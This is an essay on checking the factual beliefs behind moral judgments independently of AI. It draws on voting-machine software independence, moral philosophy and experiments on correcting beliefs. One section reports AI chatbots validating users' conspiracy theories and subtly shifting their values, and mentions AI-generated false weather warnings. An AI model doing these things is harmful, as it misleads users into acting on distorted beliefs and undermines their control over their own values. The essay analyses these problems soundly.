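# Keeping moral deliberation tied to facts that can be checked without AI

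## What a factual anchor is and when a check is independent of AI

Moral deliberation is reasoning, alone or with others, about what is right, good or worth pursuing. It draws on factual beliefs, which are beliefs about how things are or what would happen, and evidence can count against them. Someone who thinks a factory should close because it poisons a river holds a moral view that depends on a factual belief, and a water sample could show that belief to be wrong. People increasingly get such beliefs through AI systems, such as chatbots that answer questions, programs that summarise the news and feeds that choose what to show. These systems can also influence what people care about.

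A factual anchor is a source of evidence about the world that can show a belief used in a moral judgment to be wrong. (The term is unrelated to anchoring bias, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first number they saw.) The four most important anchors for this subject are direct observation, independent measurement, prediction markets, and feedback from the consequences of acting. AI can be involved in all four, so AI-independent checks are needed. These would expose an AI system's error because they do not rely on that system.

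### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), argues from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are unproblematic while others are not, and AI systems can affect how people's values change and will become better able to. The experiment *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) supports the last premise. Ammann concludes that designers of AI have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes of value and preventing legitimate ones. The second danger is easy to overlook. A chatbot that agreed with its users so reliably that they never met a reason to think again would stunt the development of their values without deceiving them about any particular fact.

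Legitimacy in Ammann's sense concerns how a person's values changed, not whether the new value is good. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he comes to love it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, but Ammann distinguishes them by how far each person steered the process and could have slowed or stopped it. She adds a third listener, who came to love jazz through videos that a recommendation algorithm kept showing him, and leaves that case undecided.

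Ammann grants that self-determination alone does not settle whether a change in values is legitimate. Children do not steer their own schooling, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Moral education tries to instil fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns treat a taste for smoking as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. So outside influence, even when deliberate, does not in itself make a change illegitimate. Deception is a clearer sign of illegitimacy. If someone revises a value because of something they learned, it matters a good deal whether what they learned is true, and factual anchors can help check that. They help less against pressure or flattery, which can work without any false statements.

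### From event to consequence

Between something happening in the world and somebody acting well or badly on account of it lies a chain:

event → observation or measurement → report → belief → moral judgment → action → consequence

Suppose a foreman has to decide whether to send his crew home on a hot afternoon. The heat is the event. A thermometer on the site hut gives a measurement, which becomes a report when somebody passes it on, perhaps through a weather app. The foreman comes to believe that the site is at 38 degrees and that people doing heavy work in such heat collapse. He judges that it would be wrong to keep the crew working and sends them home. The consequence is that the crew stays well, or loses half a day's pay for nothing. An error near the start of this chain can carry through to the end even if the foreman reasons without mistakes.

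Each of the four anchors checks a different part of the path from event to consequence. Direct observation compares the report with the event, as when the foreman steps outside. Independent measurement tests the original reading, and any report built on it, by measuring the same thing again with another instrument. Prediction markets test beliefs about what will happen. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, and who was right is later settled by a record or reading called the settlement source, which determines which side gets the money. Feedback from consequences shows what the action led to, which tests the belief that it would help.

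None of the four applies to the link between belief and moral judgment. A thermometer can show how hot the site is, but deciding how much heatstroke risk a day's pay is worth requires a moral judgment.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) divide the later links in much the same way, and their example shows why the division matters. A person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A conversation with an AI assistant might leave her believing that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might instead leave her facts intact but pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or she might keep her facts and values but send a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that does not express her position. Visiting the forest would correct the first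 mistake but do little about the second. To catch the third, she needs to reread the draft before sending it.

The team looked for all three patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, which employed the paper's first two authors. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe forms, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The team mainly measured the potential for distortion, because transcripts often do not show what users value or go on to do. They also found some cases where distortion had occurred. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had validated and then acted on them, and others sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it.

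### Degrees of AI mediation

AI mediation means that an AI system selects, alters, summarises or interprets evidence before a person receives it. Mediation comes in degrees, and evidence that an AI system made up entirely falls beyond the highest degree.

| Degree | What the AI system does | Example with temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The foreman reads a mercury thermometer |
| Selection | Chooses which items a person sees | An app shows three weather stations out of twenty |
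| Summary or interpretation | Restates the evidence or draws a conclusion from it | "A normal afternoon for July" |
| Alteration | Changes the evidence itself | Estimates fill the gaps in a station's record |
| Generation | Produces evidence with no observation behind it | A reading from a station that does not exist |

The order is rough, and it ranks evidence by how far removed it is from the event, not by how misleading it is. For example, three accurate readings from the coolest stations could mislead people more than one honest estimate.

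News organisations already grade pictures in a similar way. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary from the news industry's standards body, has separate entries for a plain digital capture, several frames merged by signal processing or non-generative AI, changes such as sharpening that don't alter the main content, edits with generative AI, and images created entirely by generative AI. Smartphone camera apps commonly merge frames, so many everyday photographs are no longer plain digital captures. Regulators have had trouble classifying images between the two extremes. The EU has been preparing a voluntary code on labelling AI content, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) records that the drafters removed their taxonomy of AI-generated and AI-assisted content in favour of a more flexible approach.

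A thermometer also stands between a person and the heat, so whether a check is independent of AI depends on which tools count as AI. A mercury thermometer works without software, because mercury expands when it warms. A digital thermometer runs code, but the code converts a voltage into degrees by a formula that an engineer wrote. An app with no sensor, by contrast, estimates the temperature of a street from patterns in past data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not legally binding, distinguish AI systems by their capacity to infer from inputs how to generate outputs, and exclude software that runs on rules set solely by people.

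That line is good enough to use, though it is less sharp than it looks. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI even though human experts supplied their knowledge, and they exclude some uses of linear regression even though regression fits its coefficients to data. Software that doesn't count as AI isn't necessarily trustworthy either. For example, a digital thermometer can have a bug that nobody notices for years.

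### A test borrowed from voting machines

Computer scientists faced the problem of undetected software faults in elections well before chatbots. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, were concerned with touch-screen machines that kept votes only in electronic form. With no second set of records to compare, officials must trust that the software was written well and that no one has tampered with it since. Rivest and Wack called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. A paperless machine does not meet this definition, but it can if it also prints a record that each voter can check and officials keep the paper for a recount. Software may still count the votes, because the paper provides a separate record for checking the result.

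Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, proposed applying the definition by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software. If the adversary could then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. The adversary need not exist; it represents the ordinary bugs that testing fails to catch.

Neither paper is about AI or moral judgment, so applying the idea to them is an adaptation. It has some support from Rivest and Wack, who suggested that one could define independence from other parts of a voting system, such as its hardware or its poll workers. In the adapted version, a check on a belief is independent of an AI system if the check could expose any false belief that an unnoticed error in that system might produce. One can apply this test by imagining that somebody has secretly swapped the AI system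 for one that gives wrong answers on the subject, and asking whether a person using the check could find out.

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, turned the original definition into mathematics, and some of what they found carries over. Let *P*[*S*] be a voting system running correct software *S*, let *v* be the votes cast, and let *a* be an audit, a procedure that examines the evidence from a run of the election and returns *F* if something is wrong. In its stronger form, their condition requires that for every altered version *S′* of the software and every run *E′* of the system with it,

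$$\big(\exists E \in exec(P[S],v):\ result(E)=result(E')\big)\ \lor\ a(E')=F.$$

Either the altered software gives a result that the correct software could also have given, or it fails the audit. A weaker form requires only that some run of the altered software would fail the audit, so other wrong results could pass. Rivest wanted only a sufficiently high probability of detection. In the adapted test, *S* is the AI system, the result is the belief a person ends up with, and *a* is a check that the person could make.

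Jamroga and colleagues stress that a voting system is software-independent only relative to a set of available audits, and an audit that is illegal or that nobody can afford does not count. Independence from AI likewise depends on which checks are available, and it can differ from person to person. Rivest and Wack noted that a blind voter may need software to read the printed ballot back, so a system that is independent for most voters may not be for that one. Someone who cannot make sense of a table of raw measurements without a chatbot is in a similar position.

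A useful check has to accept true reports, but the original wording also puts no penalty on false alarms. Read literally, it would allow a voting system that rejects every result. Similarly, a person who dismissed everything an AI system produced would never miss one of its errors, but would learn nothing from it.

### A thermometer and a summary

A foreman reads 38 degrees on a mercury thermometer. The reading is independent of AI because it would be the same if every AI system were replaced. It could still be wrong if the thermometer hangs in the sun or he misreads the scale, but those errors don't come from AI, so there is no particular reason for them to match an AI system's errors.

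If he instead gets only a one-sentence AI summary saying that the district had a normal afternoon for July, he has no way to check it independently of AI. A faulty system could produce the same sentence on a dangerous day. Nothing in the sentence would show the fault, and asking the system whether it is sure would not help.

Now suppose that the summary comes with hourly readings recorded by the instruments at the district's weather stations, and that he can open them without the AI system. The sentence he reads is as mediated as before, but he can now discover an error in it, much as a recount of paper ballots can catch a faulty scanner. A claim can therefore be heavily mediated by AI and still be checked independently of it, provided that the underlying record survives and AI did not write it. The station log would also let the foreman recover the true figures as well as learn that the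 summary was wrong. Rivest and Wack similarly called a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can correct a detected error without running the election again.

Asking a second chatbot would give him only a weak check. Rivest and Wack considered the equivalent for elections, in which two electronic systems from different vendors check each other. They advised against relying on it because a rule requiring different vendors would be hard to enforce and both records would still depend on software. Chatbots can also make correlated errors, which are mistakes that several sources tend to make on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, two chatbots that drew on the same faulty web page would agree with each other.

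The foreman's problem has already occurred in real weather warnings. Wang (2026), in *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处* ("Platform penalised for sending out AI-generated rainstorm warnings"), reported for the Beijing News that a platform in China had texted residents about extreme rain. Investigators found that it had relied entirely on AI to gather information from the web and had never checked with the local weather service, which was an independent source. The matter came to light after a complaint from the public.

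A US National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map that showed two nonexistent towns, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed the office had used AI to create the base map. Anyone with a road map could catch that error, but a road map can't show whether the wind forecast was sound. Checking the forecast takes anemometers and a day's wait. A check on one claim therefore doesn't establish whether the other claims on the page are correct.

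An available check may also go unused. Jamroga and colleagues distinguish a voting system that people could verify from an election that somebody has verified, and they cite considerable evidence that voters rarely look at the printouts their machines produce. Getting people to carry out the check means arranging audits, which is a separate problem from whether the check is independent.

Rivest's definition of software independence does not cover a voting machine that nudges the voter's choice, for example by displaying one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. He argued that there is no correct outcome to compare against until the voter has chosen. The adapted test has the same limit. The foreman can use a thermometer to check whether an AI system has misreported the temperature, but not whether months of conversation with it have made him care less about his crew. If they have,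 he may read 38 degrees correctly and still keep the crew working.

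## Where facts enter a moral judgment and where they stop

A foreman who reads 38 degrees correctly and still keeps his crew working has made no mistake about the heat. Philosophers have long asked whether any fact could show that he is wrong to keep them working, usually in the form David Hume gave the question in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morals start with statements about what is the case and then move, without comment, to statements about what ought to be. He thought they should explain this step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)*, his position is that nobody can simply deduce obligations from facts. Philosophers often call this "Hume's Law", although Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that they still argue over what the passage means.

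The foreman's two factual premises, that the site is at 38 degrees and that people who do heavy work in such heat collapse, do not by themselves imply that he ought to send the crew home. They do if he adds the moral premise that nobody should expose workers to that risk for a day's output. The argument still fails if either factual premise is false.

Hume himself gave facts a substantial role in guiding conduct. According to *A Very Brief Summary of David Hume*, he held that reason can influence conduct in two ways: by revealing that something a person would care about exists, and by finding the means to something she already wants. He considered a mistake in either to be an intellectual failing, not a moral one.

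### The forest as a sum

Suppose that the woman in Sharma and colleagues' forest example judges acts by their outcomes. To decide whether to support the development, she can list what might happen, put a value on each outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results:

$$V(a)=\sum_i P(o_i\mid a)\,v(o_i)$$

Here *a* is the act, each *o* is a possible outcome, *P* is the probability of that outcome if the act goes ahead, which is a factual belief, and *v* is the value she puts on the outcome.

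Suppose the development is certain to bring jobs, which she counts as +10, and may wipe out a species of insect, which she counts as −40. Leaving the forest alone counts as 0. If *p* is the chance of losing the species, the sum is 10 − 40*p*, so she supports the development when *p* is below 25% and opposes it when *p* is higher. Her neighbour agrees about the jobs but counts the loss of the species as only −5. His sum is 10 − 5*p*, which is still 5 if extinction is certain.

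| Chance of losing the species | Sum if the loss counts −40 | Sum if the loss counts −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6 | +9.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +8.75 |
| 40% | −6 | +8 |
| 100% | −30 | +5 |

The units are arbitrary, so doubling every value would change neither verdict. Each verdict depends on the ratio of the values. She thinks the loss is four times as bad as the jobs are good, and he thinks it is only half as bad as the jobs are good. If the jobs are certain, the chance of extinction can turn a supporter into an opponent only if that person thinks the loss is worse than the jobs are good.

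Even for her, most news about the insect would not change the verdict. A survey that raised the estimate from 10% to 40% would reverse it, but one that raised the estimate from 40% to 60% would only make her surer. A fact matters to a verdict when evidence could move the estimate past the point where the verdict changes, and a person's values determine where that point is. Someone with time to check only one claim should choose one that could change the verdict.

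Evidence about the jobs, such as the developer's accounts, might change the neighbour's mind, though no survey of the forest could do so alone. So far we have treated the jobs as certain. If they will appear only with probability *q*, his sum becomes 10*q* − 5*p*, and with *q* at 20% he opposes the development once the chance of extinction passes 40%.

The sum also shows why agreement about what to do is poor evidence of shared values. At a 10% risk, both support the development, and a bystander could easily think they care about the same things. If a new estimate put the risk at 40%, they would disagree, and further ecological research would not restore their agreement unless it brought the estimate back down.

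If a chatbot told her the risk was 10% when ecologists put it at 40%, their survey would show the mistake. The survey would not show a problem if the chatbot had instead moved her from −40 to −5.

### Duties do not add up in this way

Many people do not judge acts by adding up outcomes. Suppose the town received the forest as a gift, and the council promised the donor never to build there. In a sum of outcomes, breaking the promise would be one more negative number, which enough jobs could outweigh. Someone who thinks the council has a duty to keep its word may reject the calculation altogether.

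Facts matter to her in another way, because they decide whether the duty applies. The deed of gift could show whether the council made the promise and whether it covers this part of the forest. If the promise covers only the far side of the river, her objection disappears, though her view of promises has not changed.

When the deed is missing and the witnesses disagree, she again has to consider probability and decide how strong the evidence of a promise must be before she treats the council as bound. She needs some threshold, because forbidding any act with the slightest chance of breaking a duty would forbid nearly everything, but she cannot get that threshold from the facts.

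She may also reason well from bad evidence. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes what people have most reason to do from what it is most rational for them to do, and holds that the facts provide the reasons. If a forged deed persuades her that the council never promised anything, she may be rational in supporting the development while having a strong reason, unknown to her, to oppose it. To discover that reason she needs the real deed, because more careful moral thinking would not reveal it.

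### Arguments that facts reach further

One argument that facts can defeat moral claims starts from the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Suppose campaigners claim that a council ought to move an insect species to another forest before anyone fells a tree. If biologists establish that the insect cannot live anywhere else, the council has no such duty. But the principle can only remove duties. The campaigners may value the insect as much as before, and will probably demand next that the council leave the forest standing.

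John Dewey, the American pragmatist, objected to the idea that ends are fixed and facts merely supply the means. On his view, as Sudarminta (2014) explains it, nobody can determine an end apart from the means available. Dewey illustrated this with a comic story by Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with its means.

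The sum can account for that story without any change in values. A burnt house is one more outcome with a large negative number. The villagers need to learn that pork is not worth a house, and if somebody gives them an oven they will want pork as much as ever. Dewey has a stronger case when weighing the consequences changes what people want. McDonald describes valuation in Dewey's sense as applying to impulses that deliberation has already transformed. A town might set out to grow, find that it could do so only by losing the forest, and realise that it wants steady work for the people already there. It would still want that, rather than growth, even if it later found a way to grow and keep the forest.

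Dewey concluded that value judgments can be true or false in a practical sense. Welchman (2010) explains in *Dewey's moral philosophy* that Dewey did so without supposing that there are special moral facts for them to match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the test is whether living by a different judgment "yields more satisfactory results". This makes many more facts relevant to a value than Hume's two routes seem to allow. The moral premise remains, however, because people must still judge which results are satisfactory, and for whom.

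Hilary Putnam challenged the division between fact and value by pointing out that scientists prefer coherent and simple theories, and that these preferences are values of a kind. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarises his argument that we can't tell which theories are true without relying on such preferences. So an ecologist's estimate of 25% depends partly on her standards for a good model. That seems right, but these are standards for what to believe, and two ecologists who share them can disagree completely about how bad it would be to lose the insect.

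Putnam's other argument concerns words such as "cruel", which describe and condemn at once. Philosophers say such words express thick ethical concepts. R. M. Hare thought that one could always separate the description from the condemnation. Putnam replied, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, that nobody can say what the descriptive part of "cruel" is without using that word or a synonym. Millgram also rejects the distinction between facts and values, but in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction* he doubts that thick concepts refute it.

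When a condemnation uses a thick concept such as "reckless", evidence can sometimes show it to be wrong. If a campaigner calls the developer reckless, and then learns that the developer commissioned careful surveys and followed their advice, she should withdraw the charge. But the neighbour who counts the insect at −5 doesn't have to use the word. He can say that he knows the risk and doesn't much mind it, and his verdict would stand even if Putnam is right about how moral language works.

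The best argument for giving facts a larger role in moral judgment is that some values rest on false beliefs. Loeb (1995) gives several examples in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that he is the defence lawyer, not the accused. A philosopher thinks less of becoming a lifeguard after finding out what lifeguards earn.

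In each case, the new fact redirects or weakens one desire through another desire that does not change. The first man is still thirsty, the second presumably still wants the accused to hang, and the philosopher cares about money as much as before.

Learning a fact can sometimes end even a value that a person holds for its own sake. A woman may love a grove for its own sake because she believes it is a remnant of ancient woodland, and then find a forestry record showing that a paper company planted it in 1961. If she stops loving the grove, she has lost something she valued as an end, though she still cares about ancient woodland in general. If she goes on loving it, her love never depended on the grove's age, and she may not have known that until she read the record.

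### What a fully informed person would want

If correcting one belief can improve a desire, correcting all of a person's beliefs might reveal what is good for her. According to full-information accounts of well-being, a person's good is, roughly, what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and grasped them vividly. If such an account is right, what is good for her depends on facts about her that she could get wrong.

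In what Richard Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person confronts the relevant information repeatedly and vividly, with no other pressure on her. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after this treatment. Brandt meant the test to stay close to real psychology. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes his stipulation that a desire is irrational only so far as repeated exposure would actually diminish it. A desire that no amount of information would weaken therefore passes the test, however unpleasant it is.

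Peter Railton's version adds a step. Let A be the actual person and A+ the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning. A's good is what A+ would want A to want, which can differ from what A+ wants for herself. A+ knows every street in the city, so she doesn't need a map, but she would want A, who is lost, to look for one.

Railton also described how people might find out about their good without meeting any such advisor. In his example, which Atheist Ethicist's *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells, a dehydrated traveller named Lonnie has to choose between milk and water. Milk would make him feel worse and water better, whatever he believes. Over several trips he drinks clear liquids when he feels ill and recovers. In a passage quoted there, he eventually develops "an actual desire for such liquids" and an aversion to milk. He now wants clear liquids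 as an end, though he first wanted them only as a means. If people do acquire tastes this way, facts can change final values over time through experience. This is consistent with Hume's gap, because experience causes the new desire without logically implying that Lonnie ought to have it.

Critics in the 1980s and 1990s doubted that the idea of a fully informed person makes sense. Velleman objected that nobody can know everything, so giving a person complete knowledge means altering her mind, which could be done in many different ways. One alteration might leave her wanting a quiet life and another a famous one, so there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

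In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel called the full-information approach unworkable. He asked how the informed self could learn what each possible life is like. Suppose she lives them one after another. If she remembers the earlier lives, she can no longer experience a first kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone would, an example Sobel recalls from that paper in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). If she forgets each life before starting the next, every experience is authentic, but she has to compare the lives at some point, and her judgments at different points may conflict.

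In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern replies that this argument requires a judge who never errs, which is more than anyone requires of other moral theories. A commenter on that page adds that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for her. Both replies seem fair. Accepting them means giving up hope of a complete ranking, but most decisions don't need one.

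Connie Rosati raised a different problem, about the authority of an informed self's advice. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) starts from choices between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one, in which people come to value what the life they chose has taught them to value. Norlin (1995) explains Rosati's argument using the case of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, but the actual person may have none, and may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of herself wants for her. Rosati also argued that an advisor able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from within would have to be so changeable that she would have no settled character on which to base a preference for either.

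Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require all the information there is, and might not apply to one that requires everything the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, similarly calls the version that requires complete information and unlimited cognitive ability untenable. He defends one that requires accurate information and considered judgment about the options at hand, to a degree that can vary with the choice.

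Philosophers also dispute why information should improve a desire at all. David Enoch compared the informed self to a watch. People check a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch made the time what it is, there would be no reason to check. Enoch argued that anyone who wants to correct desires must therefore already think there is a right answer about what is good, independent of desire. Sobel replied in 2009 that there is something to get right, namely what the option would really be like. A woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she has falsely imagined. Sobel had written one of the sharpest attacks on informed-desire accounts, but now considered the approach the most plausible on offer, while granting that serious objections remained.

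The modest version seems worth accepting as far as it goes. People choose better when they have an accurate picture of their options, and false beliefs can make them want things that would disappoint them. But how information changes what people want depends on the dispositions they already have. Two people could learn everything about the insect, and one might end up at −40 and the other at −5. These accounts also describe what is good for the person doing the wanting, and the insect's survival may not benefit either of them. Railton extended his account to morality by identifying moral rightness with what is rational from a social point of view, one that includes the good of everyone affected. Someone who knew exactly what was rational from that point of view could still ask why it should outweigh her own. It takes experiments to find out how often real people's values change when they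 learn the facts.

### Instrumental values, principles and final values

How far facts constrain a value depends on the kind of value. A woman may want to save the insect because it pollinates nearby orchards. Its survival then has instrumental value for her, meaning value that comes from what it leads to, and evidence can remove that value entirely. If growers net some trees to keep the insect out and those trees bear as much fruit as the rest, she no longer has this reason to save it.

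She may instead be applying a principle, for example that nobody should destroy the last home of a species. Facts settle much of whether the principle covers this case. If there were a second population across the valley, this forest would not be the species' last home. But the insects across the valley may differ slightly from these ones. Biologists can measure the difference, though whether it is large enough for the principle to protect each group is partly a moral question. The principle itself can be challenged on factual grounds only if it rests on some further belief or if nobody could comply with it.

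Or she may think it bad in itself for a species to vanish. Its survival then has final value for her, meaning that she values it for its own sake. Facts can still show that the creature is already extinct, or that it is nothing like what she imagined, and seeing it alive may change how much she cares. But once her beliefs are accurate, no observation will show that −40 is correct and −5 mistaken. Some philosophers hold that one of these numbers is still wrong, but showing this would take moral argument, perhaps by asking the neighbour why he would grieve over a burnt painting and not over a lost species.

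People often don't know which kind of reason they have, and the same person may have all of them. One way to find out is to ask her what she would think if the orchards didn't need the insect. If she would drop her opposition, the netting trial is worth running. If she would still oppose the clearing, the trial can't settle the matter, and testing her view means arguing with her about the value itself.

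## What happens to moral judgments when people learn the facts

In interviews for *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991), the developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb asked young people about acts such as a parent spanking a child. Those who thought spanking teaches children to behave were more likely to accept it than those who didn't. When Wainryb asked them to suppose the opposite about its effects, many changed their judgment to match. So two people who disagree about spanking may both think it wrong to hurt a child for no good reason, and differ only over whether spanking does any good.

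In *Judging social issues*, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) studied more divisive subjects, including abortion and homosexuality. People's judgments on these also varied with their assumptions, for example about when life begins. But that assumption is only partly factual. A biologist can say when a heartbeat starts, but no measurement shows when ending a pregnancy becomes wrong. Some apparent disagreement about facts in such interviews may therefore be moral disagreement.

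Supposing something is also easier than coming to believe it. Wainryb's participants could imagine that spanking doesn't work and still believe that it does. Their answers show that the judgment depended on the belief, but not that evidence would have changed the belief or the judgment. Political scientists and economists have tested whether evidence changes people's beliefs and judgments by giving them accurate figures, often about immigration.

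### Correcting beliefs about immigrants

Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one study, Jack Citrin and John Sides found that people put the share at 28% when it was 12%. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) describes seven survey experiments, conducted over 11 years, that tested whether learning the true share changes people's attitudes to immigration. Typically, some respondents read the Census Bureau's figure of about 12 in every 100, others guessed before they read it, and others never saw it. In one experiment, estimates fell by six points among people who saw the figure and by 11 points among those who guessed first and were then corrected, Sides reports on the political science site Good Authority. Across the experiments, attitudes to immigration did not shift in any consistent way.

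In an earlier version of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) gave detailed results for four of these surveys. Respondents said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot). In 2006, people who only guessed the share averaged 3.51 and people who guessed and then saw the true figure averaged 3.74, so the correction seemed to make them more restrictive. In 2008, the informed group was less restrictive, averaging 3.53 against 3.83 for those who only guessed. The researchers then ran two parallel surveys in 2010, with 957 and 906 respondents, partly to see whether correcting people provokes a backlash. Information made people somewhat more restrictive in one survey and made almost no difference in the other. Across both surveys combined, the effect was 0.10 of a point with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible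 with no effect. Someone who saw only the 2006 result could have confidently drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only the 2008 result.

Suppose a woman thinks that 28% of the population are immigrants and wants fewer. She might be content with 20%. She then learns that the share is 12% and still wants fewer. Either the number was never her reason, or the share she finds acceptable has dropped below 12%. Hopkins and his co-authors lean towards the first explanation, suggesting that people form a view of immigrants for other reasons and then produce an estimate to fit it.

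The number of immigrants may also have been the wrong fact to give people. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) asked 1,193 Americans to estimate five statistics: the shares of immigrants and of undocumented immigrants in the population, and the shares of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. They then told a random half the answers. The guesses were far off. On average, participants thought about a quarter of immigrants were unemployed, when the true figure was around 6%. The economists repeated the experiment with 802 workers from an online labour marketplace, and surveyed 88% of them again four weeks later.

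The table gives average effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the uninformed group's answers varied. Higher numbers mean more favourable views of immigrants.

| Survey | Beliefs the statistics addressed | General beliefs about immigration | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Second experiment | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Second experiment, four weeks later | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

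In both experiments, the effect was weaker for questions less closely related to the statistics. The first two policy effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The effect after four weeks is distinguishable from zero, but not from the effect measured on the day. Informed participants were no more likely to sign a real petition for more green cards. They pledged 36% more to a charity that supports immigrants in the second experiment, but there was no clear difference in the first.

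The effects differed between political groups. In the two samples combined, the statistics made Republicans' policy views more favourable by about 0.15 standard deviations, and those of people who belonged to neither party by about 0.24. Democrats' policy views hardly changed. Democrats were more favourable to begin with, so the statistics gave them less reason to change. Grigorieff and colleagues note that this is the opposite of what we would expect if people resist facts that go against their politics.

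They also analysed an older survey experiment, in which people in the United States and a dozen other countries were told only the true share of immigrants. Those people became less likely to say that there were too many immigrants, but they worried about immigration as much as before and wanted the same policies. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, likewise suspected that earlier corrections had failed because the information was not relevant. They told Americans how hard it is to enter the country legally, and support for more open policies rose. This information may matter to someone who wants immigrants to wait their turn, even if the number of immigrants does not, because many people have almost no legal way to enter.

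Relevance can't be the whole explanation, though. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about how many Mexican immigrants receive welfare, a common complaint about them. Attitudes again barely moved. Rovelo and colleagues found signs, which they call suggestive, that people had instead changed their idea of what an acceptable immigrant is like. A man who objects that half of immigrants are on welfare, then learns that the share is much lower, can keep his objection by deciding that the lower share is also too high. This is compatible with the findings of Grigorieff and colleagues, who measured beliefs and policy views but not the standard people hold immigrants to.

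### The death penalty

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result in a separate opinion. The court interprets the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment in light of "evolving standards of decency", so public opinion matters. Most Americans supported executions, but Marshall argued that they knew almost nothing about the subject and, if fully informed, would find the penalty "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He did not expect information to change the minds of people who support it as retribution, meaning that murderers deserve to die whatever good or harm comes of it. Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* recounts how these claims set off a flurry of research.

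*Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Vidmar and Sarat, 1976) reports one of the first tests of whether information changes people's support for the death penalty, with 181 randomly chosen adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Support fell after people received information, especially about the penalty's practical effects, though perhaps not far enough to put a majority against it. In a 1981 study with only 39 participants, all volunteers, Vidmar and Dittenhoffer found a much larger change. Opposition among Canadian students who received information rose from 33% to about 71%.

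Charles Lord and colleagues got a very different result in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and gave them research for and against the claim that it deters murder. Each group became more convinced of its original view. People often cite this study as proof that facts backfire, but Grigorieff and colleagues point to newer experiments in which backfiring seems to be uncommon.

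Reading an essay or two is hardly enough to make someone fully informed, so the criminologist Robert Bohm and his colleagues studied students in semester-long university courses on the death penalty. Support for it tended to fall over the course, while students who believed in retribution tended to keep their opinions, as Marshall had predicted. In later follow-ups, many students who had changed their minds had moved back toward their original views. Marla Sandys found no such reversal a year after her own course, but she had only 23 students.

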